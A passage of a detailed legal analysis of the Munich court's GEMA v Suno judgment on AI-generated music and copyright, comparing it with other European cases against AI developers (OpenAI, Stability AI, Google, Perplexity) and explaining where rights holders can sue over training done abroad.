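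The argument still requires other users who would obtain the songs, and GEMA had filed no recording made by such a user. The court inferred that such users existed from the memorisation, the number of visitors and evidence that people paste in well-known lyrics to make cover versions. That evidence included a February 2025 Reddit post by a user surprised that Suno had begun to reject original lyrics. The inference is reasonable for hits like these but would be weaker for an obscure song.

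A higher court could remove the inconsistency by treating the songs that needed only a few prompts as available on demand. It could also uphold the claim about the recordings and dismiss the one about the offer. The second outcome would help Suno, because the order on the offer covers any music application that uses such a model, while the order on the recordings refers to the six that GEMA filed. For now, Suno must pay all the costs of the case, because the court considered GEMA's partial defeat minor.

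### Recognisable adaptations

None of the six recordings is an exact copy of the original. But under Section 23 of the Copyright Act, an author's rights also cover adaptations and other altered versions, unless the new work keeps a sufficient distance from the old one. Suno argued that its recordings kept that distance.

The court asked whether an average listener would recognise at least one creative element of the original. It relied on *Mio*, a December 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice, under which the test is the creative details rather than the overall impression. Taking even a small part of a work can infringe if that part is creative in itself. The Munich judges considered themselves average listeners and refused Suno's request for an expert. They also saw no need to distinguish adaptation from copying, since recording an adaptation also makes a reproduction.

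Many of the differences Suno pointed to had little effect on what a listener hears, and people recognise cover versions despite much larger changes. The recording of "Forever Young" doubles the beat and leaves out the trumpet solo. In "Mambo No. 5", some notes are a semitone too low, which the judges thought sounded like slightly careless singing.

"Rasputin" is a harder case. The court accepted that the second part of its verse clearly resembles a Turkish folk song, "Kâtibim", and found the composers' originality mainly in how they joined the verse to a new chorus. The recording repeats this combination with an identical rhythm, but it only loosely matches the chorus, which is the composers' own contribution.

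"Daddy Cool" raises a similar problem. Suno's own expert accepted that the string riff was original, but Suno's recording follows the strings only loosely. It is closer to the vocal melody, in which the expert saw very little originality. The court emphasised that the chorus answers the verse, although question and answer is a common technique that any songwriter may use. Its finding is more convincing where it relies on the melody and rhythm that the recording took from the song.

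GEMA also argued that the recordings distorted the songs, which would violate the authors' moral rights under Section 14. The court did not decide this because GEMA had already won its injunction on other grounds.

### Why Suno was responsible and not the user

Suno argued that GEMA alone was responsible because GEMA had entered complete lyrics to produce an infringement. The court had to address this argument separately for communication to the public and for copying, since different rules govern each.

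EU law distinguishes between those who communicate a work to the public themselves and those who help others do so. A video platform that hosts other people's uploads is liable only under further conditions, mainly that it plays a central role and acts deliberately. The court held that Suno communicated the songs itself, because it determined what the generator could play by choosing the training data and training the generator on it.

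In case a higher court disagrees, the judges added that Suno also met the further conditions. Users could not have received the songs without Suno's model, and Suno earned money from the service. The judges also found that Suno had acted deliberately, since specialists had known about memorisation since a 2021 study at the latest. This finding is the weakest part of the alternative argument, because the study tested language models and Suno denied knowing that its music model had memorised anything. The public tutorials on making cover versions are better evidence that Suno could expect such results.

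To decide who was responsible for the copying, the court applied German rules that come from criminal law and depend on who controls the process. Suno compared its service to an internet radio recorder, for which German courts treat the user as the maker of the copy. The court rejected the comparison because a recorder stores a broadcast that the user has selected, while Suno's model supplied melodies that were not in GEMA's prompts. Merely triggering the process did not make the user the maker of the copy.

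The court's test depends on who determines the music, even when the user hopes to get a particular song, as GEMA's staff obviously did when they entered the lyrics and title of "Big in Japan". This test is sensible because someone who enters only the words has not given the generator the tune.

The court left open the possibility of a different result where a user provokes the output with leading instructions. Suno also lets users upload sample recordings, and a user who uploaded the original song would be supplying the melody. The sound-alike lyrics that Roh and colleagues used to get past Suno's filter are a harder case, because they contain no music but the user has chosen them to defeat a safeguard.

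The ruling also does not protect users who publish songs they have generated. Suno runs a service on which users can share songs, but GEMA did not sue over it, so the court did not decide who is liable for songs published there.

German law also requires fault before a court can award damages. The judges found that Suno had been at least negligent, because anyone who uses protected works must carefully check that they have permission. Suno is liable for the German acts from 1 July 2023, as it released its beta version that month.

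### Copies that last only minutes

The court found that copies of the recordings were made in Germany both on the edge servers, while the generator was still working, and in the memory of users' devices. If Suno moved its servers abroad, users' devices in Germany would still make copies there.

Suno relied on Section 44a of the Copyright Act, which permits certain transient copies made as part of a technical process. The copies must have no independent economic significance and must serve either transmission by an intermediary or a lawful use of the work.

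The court found economic significance because users can listen before a song is finished, which makes the service more attractive and helps Suno keep its customers. This reason is rather broad, since almost any temporary storage makes an online service faster. The court reasoned more convincingly that Suno was not just passing on someone else's data, and that a copy cannot serve a lawful use when the communication it supports is itself an infringement.

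### Why the hosting defence did not apply

Suno's last defence relied on the Digital Services Act, the EU regulation on online intermediaries. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal content that its users provide as long as it does not know about the content, or acts quickly once it finds out. Suno described itself as a neutral technical platform for content that its users generate.

The court did not decide whether Article 6 applies to injunctions, because the recordings were Suno's own content. EU case law protects operators whose role is technical, automatic and passive, but not those whose active role gives them knowledge or control of the content. Users had provided lyrics, a title and a style, but Suno's model had produced the music, and GEMA was suing only over the music.

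Suno also argued that hosts are liable for content they have adopted as their own only under Article 6(3), a special rule for online marketplaces that can appear to be the seller. The court rejected this because Article 6(1) protects only the storage of information that users provide, and the Court of Justice looks at an operator's role to decide whether Article 6(1) covers it, not at whether the operator has adopted the content.

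The same reasoning would probably apply to generated songs that users publish on Suno's sharing service, because publication does not change who produced the music. Suno would have a stronger hosting defence for audio that users upload themselves.

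## Other European cases about models trained abroad

Other developers have also faced European copyright claims over models trained elsewhere. *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI* (Poesen, 2025) explains that, under Article 8(1) of Rome II, the starting point is that the law of the country where a developer trains its model governs the training. A claimant relying on European copyright must therefore identify something the developer did in Europe. GEMA did this for its German claims against Suno and pleaded American law for the rest. Other claimants have mostly relied on the law of the country where they sued.

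| Case | Defendant based in | Place of training | Law relied on | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI (Munich) | Ireland and the United States | Not part of the ruling | German copyright law | GEMA largely won in November 2025; appeal pending |
| Getty Images v Stability AI (London) | England | Outside the UK | UK copyright and trade mark law | Copyright claim failed in November 2025; appeal pending |
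| Like Company v Google (Budapest, with questions to the EU Court of Justice) | Ireland | Not established | EU press publishers' right | Advocate General's opinion in November 2026; judgment to come |
| Koda v Suno (Copenhagen) | United States | United States | Danish copyright law | Pending |
| RTI and Medusa v Perplexity (Italy) | United States | Not reported | Not reported | Pending |

### GEMA v OpenAI

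The Munich chamber that decided the Suno case had ruled against OpenAI on 11 November 2025. GEMA had sued two OpenAI companies, one Irish and one American, over the lyrics of nine German songs. The songwriters included Herbert Grönemeyer, Rolf Zuckowski and Kristina Bach, according to Thyagarajan's report for an Indian legal news site, *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*.

GEMA had less trouble with its evidence against OpenAI than it later had against Suno. It asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as how long the text of a particular song was, and the chatbot printed the lyrics in full or in part. The court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright under German law in two ways. Its models contained the lyrics in a form that could be reproduced, and it had reproduced the lyrics and made them available to the public through the chatbot's answers. As in the Suno case, the judges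 held the company responsible rather than the user.

The two results differ mainly on the making-available claim. GEMA won it against OpenAI, whose chatbot gave the lyrics in answer to a simple question, and lost it against Suno, where reproducing a song could take many attempts.

The court did not have to decide whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully in the United States to find either infringement. The first finding concerned what the models contained after training, although Thyagarajan describes it as copying "during the training phase". German law would have covered a copy made during training only if the training had taken place in Germany. GEMA therefore avoided a dispute about fair use, but it also obtained no ruling on whether OpenAI may train on the lyrics abroad.

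GEMA could not have relied on section 131 of the Collecting Societies Act, the basis for jurisdiction in Suno, against both companies. Section 131 might have supported a training claim against the American company, but Brussels I bis governs jurisdiction over the Irish one.

OpenAI asked for six months to comply, but the judges refused because they found it had been at least negligent, having known about the risk of memorisation since 2021 at the latest. They also ordered OpenAI to disclose the extent of the infringement. Thyagarajan gives the damages as 4,620.70 euros, but that figure is probably GEMA's legal costs from before the suit. The Munich Regional Court I ordered Suno to pay a similar sum, 5,049.70 euros, for such costs and left the damages for later.

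OpenAI's appeal was still pending on 19 August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons, and no report of a decision has appeared since. The appeal judges will have to decide whether a model's parameters can be a copy, and GEMA's claim over Suno's German servers depends on the same point. They will not have to consider American fair use or jurisdiction over foreign training, which Reed Smith points out are untested additions in the Suno judgment. Even a complete victory for GEMA against OpenAI would therefore leave those parts of the Suno ruling without support from a higher court.

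### Why Getty dropped its training claim

A week before the Munich court ruled against OpenAI, the High Court of England and Wales reached a very different result. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty complained about the training, the generated images and the model itself.

By the end of the trial, Getty's only remaining copyright claim was about the model itself. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training or development in the UK and dropped its claims over training and outputs. Its database right claim also ended because it depended on the same acts.

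Getty dropped its training claim against Stability AI. The difficulty was the applicable law, because Getty relied on UK copyright, which covers only acts in the UK, and the copying had happened elsewhere. Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), a Scottish law firm's commentary, says that Getty dropped the claim "for jurisdictional reasons". The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article from a British journalists' union branch, also treats jurisdiction as the obstacle. But Stability is an English company, so an English court could hear a case against it.

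Getty could perhaps have continued the claim in London by relying on American copyright. In *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth* (2011), a dispute over *Star Wars* helmets, the UK Supreme Court held that English courts can hear American copyright infringement claims against defendants over whom they have jurisdiction. An English judge would then have had to rule on fair use, as the Munich judges did. Getty would not have needed a special rule like Section 131, because its defendant was based in England. Getty instead sued Stability separately in the American courts.

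### Why the English judge found no infringing copy

Getty used its remaining argument to challenge foreign training under UK law. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 distinguishes primary infringement, such as copying a photograph, from secondary infringement, which includes importing or dealing in infringing copies. To prove secondary infringement, a claimant must show that the defendant handled an article in one of these ways, that the article was an infringing copy, and that the defendant knew or had reason to believe it was.

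Under section 27(3), an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, even if it was made lawfully abroad. The rule applies most obviously to CDs or books that a foreign manufacturer produced without the UK owner's permission. Getty applied it to Stable Diffusion, arguing that training the model in the UK would have involved copying Getty's photographs, so the finished model was an infringing copy when it was imported.

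Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so the claim did not fail because a model consists of data. But she held that an infringing copy must itself be a copy, and the model's finished weights did not store or reproduce the photographs, although the photographs had influenced them during training. The copies Stability made while producing the model did not make the model an infringing copy.

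The Munich judges found that Suno's model contained the six songs, while the English judge found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not reproduce Getty's images. Because these findings differed, The Freelance overstates the conflict when it writes that the Munich court "directly contradicted" the English ruling. On the English judge's reasoning, a claimant who proved that a model had memorised a work would have a much better case.

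Courts may still disagree about what counts as containing a work. The Munich court accepted a recognisable version of each song as enough. An English court might ask for closer evidence of what the weights store, and new rulings of the EU Court of Justice no longer bind UK courts.

### What Getty's appeal could change

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025. Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy without containing a copy. In *Press Gazette*, Tobitt (2025) quotes the judge's view that the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software generally. Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026* reports that she acknowledged the Court of Appeal might reach a different conclusion. Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

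A win for Getty could have wider consequences than the Munich judgment. A British court would assess foreign training against UK law whenever a company brought the resulting model into the country, without having to apply American law or find that the model had memorised any work. Any copyright owner could use the rule, not just collecting societies. Getty would still have to meet the other conditions, and its argument is difficult because "copy" ordinarily implies some resemblance to an original.

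The judge refused Stability permission to appeal against a finding that it had infringed Getty's trade marks to a limited extent, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. She also had the order record that Getty withdrew its primary copyright case at the end of the proceedings and that the court had not decided it. Stability therefore cannot cite the judgment as a finding that its training was lawful.

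### Like Company v Google: the first case before the EU Court of Justice

The most important pending European case concerns Google's chatbot Gemini and Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news sites that earn money from advertising. In July 2023, one of the sites reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to keep freshwater dolphins in an aquarium at Lake Balaton. An unknown user later asked Gemini to summarise the article, and the summary included pool dimensions that the article never mentioned (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

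Like Company sued Google Ireland in the Budapest Regional Court, alleging that Google had trained Gemini's language models on its articles and reproduced those articles in answers. The claim covers the period from 13 June 2023 to 31 May 2024. Like Company relies on Article 15(1) of the 2019 copyright directive, which gives press publishers a separate right over the online use of their publications, and does not claim copyright in the articles.

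On 3 April 2025 the Hungarian court referred four questions to the EU Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The Court held a hearing on 10 March 2026. Commentators afterwards expected a quick result but disagreed on what would come first. Reed Smith mentioned September 2026 both as the date of the judgment and as the date of the Advocate General's opinion, but neither appeared that month.

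Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered the opinion on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution, which the judges often follow but may reject. The judges had not yet ruled in late November, when Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* listed the case as under deliberation.

### What the Advocate General says about training

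Szpunar advises the Court not to answer the two training questions, for two reasons. Nothing shows that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles. Even if it had, the right that Like Company relies on would not cover the training, because training a language model is not an "online use" of a press publication.

This problem is specific to the press publishers' right. GEMA relied on authors' rights over its songs, which are not limited to online use. It could also rely on Suno's admission that the songs were in its training data, whereas Like Company had no such admission.

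Szpunar nevertheless gives his views on training in case the judges want them. He considers that training involves acts of reproduction, but that the text and data mining exception generally permits them (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, press release, 2026). He warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on these matters are only provisional.

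Szpunar's general rule is hard to reconcile with the Munich judges' remark, in paragraph 304 of the Suno judgment, that the exception does not cover training on protected works at all if developers cannot prevent memorisation. If the Court of Justice adopted his view, that remark would probably no longer be good law, but the result against Suno might still stand because the Munich court also found that Suno lacked lawful access to the recordings.

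Szpunar's reasoning on access helps GEMA. When he discusses how a chatbot fetches articles, he counts circumventing effective technical measures as unlawful access, whether those measures restrict access or extraction. YouTube's rolling cipher fits that description because it hinders downloading, though not listening. Szpunar was not discussing training at that point, so a court would have to extend his argument to cover it.

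The opinion also discusses whether EU law can protect works against training carried out outside the EU, and it examines the trained model separately. These questions matter most for GEMA's dispute with Suno, but they belong to the part of the opinion that Szpunar calls hypothetical. If the judges follow his advice on admissibility, their judgment will not settle either question.

### What he says about the chatbot's answers

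The two questions about Gemini's answers do not depend on where Google trained its models. Gemini can search the web while responding to a user and base its answer on the pages it finds, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The relevant copying then happens when someone uses the chatbot, after training. Szpunar considers that EU law can regulate this use without breaching the principle of territoriality.

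He would let chatbots repeat the facts in a news article, because the press publishers' right protects a publisher's investment in its publication and not the news itself. The provider may infringe in two situations:

- The chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall.
- The answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, so that the user no longer needs to read the original.

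Rijo reports that paraphrasing does not automatically avoid infringement, and that a publisher does not consent to this use merely by putting an article online for free. Like Company may still lose. Szpunar thinks its dolphin example probably fails the test, which is understandable, given how much of the summary had no basis in the article.

Szpunar's test for making a publication available to the public is stricter, because the form of expression must, as a rule, be *systematically* recognisable in the chatbot's answers. That supports the Munich court's decision to dismiss GEMA's making-available claim, because GEMA had not shown that Suno's generator reproduced the songs reliably. It fits less well with the court's finding, on the same evidence, that the broader right of communication to the public was infringed. Suno could argue on appeal that occasional similar recordings are not enough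 for that right either. GEMA could answer that he was interpreting a press publisher's right and a different paragraph of the InfoSoc Directive.

Szpunar also uses a different test for responsibility. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, the provider is liable if the infringing use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter that use credibly and effectively. The Munich judges held Suno responsible mainly because it had chosen the training data and trained the model. Under Szpunar's test, a developer's filters would matter more. That would have helped Suno little if GEMA is right that Suno's filters were not in place when the suit began, but it could help a developer that had good filters from the start.

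### Why the Munich judges did not refer questions in Suno

The Munich judges heard the Suno case one day before the Like Company hearing. They refused to refer their own questions to the EU Court of Justice because, SKW Schwarz reports, they found the existing case law clear enough. Under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a national court may refer a question about EU law if it needs the answer to decide its case. Normally, only a court whose decisions cannot be appealed must refer, and even that court need not do so if the answer is already clear. The Munich Regional Court is a first-instance court, so it was not obliged to refer, and a higher court could still do so on appeal.

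The refusal to refer questions to the Court of Justice is easier to justify for some of Suno's points than for others. That Court has often ruled on communication to the public, and its judgment in *Mio* covers recognisable adaptations. But it has not ruled on whether the parameters of an AI model can be a reproduction of the works it was trained on, or whether the text and data mining exception covers such a copy, so the Munich judges had to decide these points themselves. A Hungarian court had already found related questions uncertain enough to refer.

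The judges had practical reasons not to wait. The chamber had decided the same points against OpenAI in November 2025, so a reference in the Suno case would have meant treating its own recent ruling as doubtful. A reference would also have taken a long time. The opinion in Like Company came 19 months after the reference, and the judgment is still outstanding.

A reference to the Court of Justice would also have done little to resolve the training claim. That court interprets EU law, so it could not have told the Munich judges what fair use means or whether Section 131 covers acts abroad. Its answers would have concerned the model stored in Germany, the service and the recordings.

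The question may still reach the Court of Justice from Germany. The Munich Court of Appeals can refer it in the OpenAI case. If either dispute reaches the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, that court must refer any unclear point of EU law that decides the case. The Federal Court of Justice already has another appeal before it, about the text and data mining exception. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker*, the lower court in that case required right holders to reserve their rights in a machine-readable form. The Munich judges did not decide that point in the Suno case.

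### Koda's case against Suno

Koda, a Danish collecting society with more than 52,000 members, became the second European society to sue Suno when it filed in the Copenhagen City Court on 4 November 2025, the day of the Getty judgment. Koda (2025) says it has concrete evidence of infringement for each song in the case, including Aqua's "Barbie Girl", MØ's "Final Song" and Laid Back's "Sunshine Reggae". It accuses Suno of training on its members' music without permission or payment, and Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued again* quotes it as calling this "the biggest theft in music history".

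Koda relies on the Danish Copyright Act and also complains about the songs that Suno generates. It asked the City Court to pass the case to a higher court because the case raises fundamental issues, according to Wieduwilt in *Denmark's Koda sues Suno for copying Aqua's "Barbie Girl" and other hits*.

The training part of Koda's claim looks difficult because Suno trained its models in the United States and Danish copyright, like German copyright, is territorial. Denmark does not take part in Rome II, so the Copenhagen court will use Danish rules instead of Article 8(1) to determine the applicable law. Those rules could in principle lead it to American law, but Koda would then have to deal with fair use and would need a Danish basis for jurisdiction over the American acts. The German statute that helped GEMA does not apply in Denmark.

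Koda has a better chance with its claims about what happened in Denmark, where the same directives apply and the Munich reasoning on recognisable songs could persuade a judge. *Historic ruling against Suno for illegal use of music*, an article in the Danish musicians' magazine Artisten, describes the German decision as relevant to Koda's case. To succeed in claiming that the model itself is a copy, Koda would also have to show that Suno kept the model on a server in Denmark. Suno may not have done so, because a company can serve Danish users quickly from a server in a neighbouring country.

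### Claims in Italy and France

In December 2025 the Italian companies RTI, a broadcaster, and Medusa, a film company, sued the American AI company Perplexity. Taylor Wessing describes this as the first Italian lawsuit against Perplexity for copyright infringement and lists it as pending. The companies say Perplexity uses their films and programmes to train its models without permission. Italy takes part in Rome II, so Italian copyright law will not cover the training if it happened in the United States. The companies would have to plead American law or identify something Perplexity did in Italy.

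In March 2025, three associations of French publishers and authors sued Meta in a Paris court over the use of books to train its language models. If Meta did the copying abroad, they too will have to base their claims on either an act in France or foreign law.

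## Where other rights holders can sue AI developers in Europe

Section 131 is open only to collecting societies, so the French publishers and authors suing Meta cannot bring a training claim the way GEMA did, and neither can record companies or individual songwriters. The Munich judgment therefore supports Reed Smith's warning to AI developers that "offshore training is no safe harbor" only where a collecting society is suing.

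Other rights holders need another rule that gives a European court jurisdiction. Which rule they can use depends mainly on whether the developer has its seat in the EU.

### Developers based in the EU

Article 4 of Brussels I bis lets a claimant sue a company in the member state where it is domiciled. Under Article 63, a company is domiciled where it has its registered office, central administration or principal place of business. An American group's subsidiary with a registered office in Dublin can therefore be sued in Ireland.

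The home court can hear claims about what the company did anywhere in the world. In *Owusu v Jackson* (2005), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the home court may not decline a case on the ground that a court outside the EU would be more suitable. In *BSH v Electrolux* (2025), the Court of Justice allowed a Swedish court to decide whether a Swedish company had infringed a Turkish patent. On that basis, a songwriter, a record company or a collecting society could ask an Irish court to rule on an Irish developer's training in the United States. Ireland takes part in Rome II, so the court would apply American law, including fair use.

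Two further rules can allow claims in the courts of other member states. Article 7(2) lets claimants sue over a wrongful act in the place where the harmful event occurred. The Court of Justice has long read this as either the place where the defendant acted or the place where the damage arose.

Article 8(1) lets a claimant sue several defendants together in the home court of one of them if the claims are so closely connected that separate judgments might conflict. In *Painer* (2011), a photographer sued one Austrian and four German newspaper publishers in Vienna over her portraits. The Court of Justice allowed this even though the claims rested on different countries' copyright laws.

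A claimant could use Article 8(1) to sue an Irish developer in Munich by also suing a German company, such as one that had built the developer's model into its own product. It is doubtful whether this would cover the developer's training in the United States, because that claim would concern different acts and a different law from the claim against the German company. Article 8(1) does not help against American companies, because the Court of Justice decided in *Land Berlin v Sapir* (2013) that it applies only to defendants domiciled in the EU.

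### Pinckney and Hejduk: one country's damage at a time

Two decisions determine how Article 7(2) applies to online copyright infringement. Peter Pinckney, a musician living in Toulouse, found that an Austrian company had pressed his songs on a CD without his permission. British companies were selling the CD through websites accessible in France. Pinckney sued the Austrian company in Toulouse. In *Pinckney v KDG Mediatech* (C-170/12, 2013), the Court of Justice held that the French court had jurisdiction because French law protected the songs and customers in France could order the CD. The Austrian company did not need to have targeted France, but the French court could rule only on the damage there.

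The Court of Justice confirmed this in *Hejduk v EnergieAgentur.NRW* (C-441/13, 2015). A German energy agency had put Pez Hejduk's photographs of buildings on its website, and she claimed 4,050 euros in Vienna, where she lived. The Court of Justice let her sue there because people in Austria could see the photographs, but again only for the damage in Austria. It rejected the Advocate General's view that damage of this kind was too hard to locate and that she should have to sue where the agency had acted.

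According to a report in an Austrian law journal, *Zur Zuständigkeit für Rechtsverletzungen durch „Internet-Rundfunk“* (2017), a music collecting society sued a Luxembourg company that sold satellite programmes to Austrian customers through websites. The Austrian Supreme Court held that jurisdiction lies with the courts of the member state where the infringed copyright is protected.

A rights holder can therefore sue an EU-based developer in any member state where its service is available, but can recover only for the damage in that country. A songwriter who wants compensation for the whole EU has to sue either in the developer's home country or in all 27 member states. Both decisions concerned damages, but a court with such limited jurisdiction could presumably also order a developer to stop infringing in the court's own country, though not worldwide.

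*Pinckney* may also matter for developers that license their models to others. The Austrian company had only pressed the CDs, and other companies had sold them. If an Irish developer supplies a model to a separate company whose app reproduces songs in France, a French court could have jurisdiction over the developer for the damage in France, but it would still have to decide whether the developer is liable.

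Neither decision helps rights holders sue in Europe over training in the United States. An American copyright protects a song only in the United States, so any damage from infringing it arises there. The copying also takes place there. Article 7(2) gives jurisdiction only to courts in member states, so rights holders would usually have to bring such a claim in the developer's home court.

### Developers based outside the EU

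Article 6 of Brussels I bis leaves most suits against non-EU companies to national law, but companies in Switzerland, Norway and Iceland are an exception. Those countries belong to the Lugano Convention, which has nearly the same rules, so a Swiss developer is in much the same position as an Irish one. The United Kingdom is in neither the EU nor the Convention, so a German collecting society for images could try to use Section 131 against London-based Stability AI, as GEMA did against Suno.

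For infringements in Germany, Section 32 of the German Code of Civil Procedure gives much the same result as *Pinckney*. The results for EU-based and American developers differ when the claim concerns training abroad.

### Five examples

The table assumes that the developer trained its model in the United States and offers it to users in the claimant's country.

| Claimant and developer | Court | Acts covered | Applicable law | Damages |
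|---|---|---|---|---|
| German collecting society v US developer | Munich, under Sections 131 VGG and 32 ZPO | Model, service and outputs in Germany; training in the US | German law for acts in Germany; US law for the training | Germany and the US |
| Record label or single author v US developer | Munich, under Section 32 ZPO | Model, service and outputs in Germany | German law | Germany only |
| German collecting society v developer based in Ireland | Munich, under Article 7(2) | Infringements in Germany | German law | Germany only |
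| | Dublin, under Article 4 | Infringements anywhere | Law of each country for which the society seeks protection | All countries |
| Danish collecting society v US developer | Copenhagen, under Danish rules | Infringements in Denmark | Danish law | Denmark only |
| | Munich, if Section 131 covers foreign societies | As for a German society | As for a German society | Germany and the US |
| German collecting society v US developer without European servers | Munich, under Sections 131 VGG and 32 ZPO | Service and outputs in Germany; training in the US | German law for acts in Germany; US law for the training | Germany and the US |

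GEMA's position against Suno is the first example. Before the ruling, Lutzi expected that a decision accepting jurisdiction would give German collecting societies a basis for future claims against AI companies. German collecting societies also include VG Wort for writers and VG Bild-Kunst for visual artists. But Section 131 covers only the infringement of rights that the society manages, so a society that mostly collects statutory payments would first need to obtain the relevant rights from its members, as GEMA did through its supplementary agreements.

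A record label can sue in Munich over acts in Germany. Its right covers only a particular recording, so it has to show that the developer used or stored that recording in Germany.

An individual songwriter may not be able to sue. Several of the composers in the Suno case gave GEMA the exclusive right to use their songs in AI systems, so GEMA would normally bring the claim. Section 12 of the Collecting Societies Act lets a songwriter withdraw rights from a society on no more than six months' notice, but the songwriter could then no longer rely on Section 131.

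### Could a label join a society to use Section 131?

LG München I saw little risk that other rights holders would use GEMA to bring their foreign disputes to Munich. But it considered only cases where GEMA enforces someone else's claim in its own name. A rights holder could also transfer the right itself to a society, which is how collecting societies normally work. Section 9 of the Act requires a society to manage the rights a rights holder chooses, for the countries they choose, if these fall within the society's field of activity and there is no objective reason to refuse.

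Labels might be able to use this rule through GVL, the German society for performers and record producers, whose members could decide to extend its work to AI training. A for-profit rights agency that its rights holders neither own nor control could not use it. The Act classes such an agency as an "independent management entity", and Section 131 is not among the few rules that Section 4 applies to these entities.

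The court said that its reading does not give German courts excessive jurisdiction. That would be less convincing if many labels and publishers gave their American training rights to German collecting societies. The societies would still have to show that the developer had infringed in Germany and that they held the American rights.

### A developer with an Irish subsidiary

American corporate groups often divide their business between several companies. According to Taylor Wessing, GEMA's earlier suit named both OpenAI, L.L.C. and OpenAI Ireland Ltd. A training claim against the Irish company would belong in the Dublin courts, because Section 131 does not apply to it.

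Section 131 could still apply to the American company, but only if that company had also infringed in Germany. Suppose an American parent trains the model, and only its Irish subsidiary stores it in Germany and offers it to users there. The parent is then responsible for the training and the subsidiary for the German infringements, so GEMA could not combine the claims under Section 131. It could not use Article 8(1) to join them in Munich either, because neither company has its seat in Germany.

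This could be the most effective way for a developer to avoid the Munich reasoning, but it might not work. GEMA would allege that the parent also took part in the German infringements, for example by supplying the model and controlling how the service works, and a coherent allegation is enough for jurisdiction under Section 32. The two companies would therefore need to be truly separate, and putting a different name on the terms of service would probably not be enough.

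### Can a society from another country use Section 131?

Koda wants the Copenhagen court to rule on both Suno's training and its service, according to Koda's *Information about AI services and music*. For the training in the United States, Koda might have a better chance in Munich, if it can rely on Section 131.

The wording favours Koda. According to the German Federal Ministry of Justice's *Act on the Management of Copyright and Related Rights by Collecting Societies* (2016), an English translation of the VGG, a collecting society is an organisation whose sole or main purpose is to manage copyright for several rights holders for their collective benefit. Its members must control it, or it must be non-profit. The definition does not require a seat in Germany. (The translation has a mistake in Section 131 itself. It refers to the home court of the "infringed party", where the German text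 refers to the infringer. This may be why the Transnational Litigation Blog placed the court at the society's seat.)

The Act also has special rules for societies from elsewhere in the EU. According to the German government's 2016 bill, the authorities in a society's home country are mainly responsible for supervising it. The society needs a German permit only to manage certain rights, and if it breaks the rules, the German authority can ask the home authority to act. A society from outside the European Economic Area generally needs a German permit to manage rights under the German Copyright Act, so it would find Section 131 harder to use.

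The Munich court's reasons apply less well to a foreign collecting society than the wording does. The judges relied partly on Germany's strict regulation of collecting societies, but according to the 2016 bill, societies based elsewhere in Europe may face less strict rules. Suno could also argue that a Danish society enforcing the rights of mostly Danish authors lacks two of the three connections with Germany that the court listed as a fallback.

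Koda could answer that EU law forbids Germany from treating a society worse because it comes from another member state. This argument is strong because all EU societies must comply with the same 2014 directive on collective rights management, which the German Act implements. A German court would probably have to let a Danish society sue on the same terms as GEMA, or reconsider whether regulation justifies the forum.

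A more practical obstacle is that Koda may not manage its members' rights in Germany. The bill describes a traditional system in which each society licensed music from around the world in its own country, through reciprocal agreements with the other societies. Several bodies now share the online rights, however. If GEMA manages the German rights in "Barbie Girl", Koda cannot base a case on their infringement. GEMA could sue instead if it had also received the rights for AI training in the United States.

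If a Munich court did admit Koda, the judges' reading of Section 131(2) would also allow Koda to add its claims about Denmark. The court could then decide the German, Danish and American parts of the dispute in one trial, applying each country's law to its part.

### What moving the servers would change

If a US developer removes its models from German servers, it avoids the claim over stored models from then on, because the Munich court expressly limited its order on storage to German territory.

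A German court would still have jurisdiction if the developer had no server in Germany, because LG München I based jurisdiction on Suno's offer to users in Germany. GEMA could therefore still sue over the service and its outputs, and could still add claims about the training. It would have more to prove on the merits, because it would need evidence that the developer targeted German users.

The effect on damages would probably be small, because the developer's revenue in Germany comes from users, who pay the same wherever the server is.

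Moving the model to another European country could even add a claim. Dutch copyright law, which implements the same EU directive, applies to a copy on a Dutch server. A claimant could sue over that copy in the Netherlands, and a German collecting society that managed the Dutch rights could try to include it in a Munich case. Developers that let users download a model face a separate problem, because each download to a computer in Germany creates a new copy there.

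To avoid Section 131, a developer has to keep its service from infringing in Germany, either by leaving the German market or by preventing the model from reproducing protected songs. If it leaves, the court still has jurisdiction over infringements that happened before then.

### Suing where the developer has property

Section 23 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which GEMA relied on only as a fallback, is the most promising German alternative for a label or songwriter suing over AI training in the United States.

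The edge servers would not count as Suno's property, since they belonged to an outside provider. Besides buildings and bank accounts, a German trade mark or money owed by a customer can be enough. The law treats a debt as located where the debtor is based, so an unpaid invoice to a business in Munich is property in Munich.

Section 23 also requires a sufficient connection with Germany, which is harder to establish. A Berlin label that sues over its German artists could point to the same facts as GEMA. Even if a higher court agrees with Freshfields that the claimant's seat and the authors' nationality should not matter, the label could still rely on the close relationship between the German and American infringements. An American label with American artists could rely only on that relationship.

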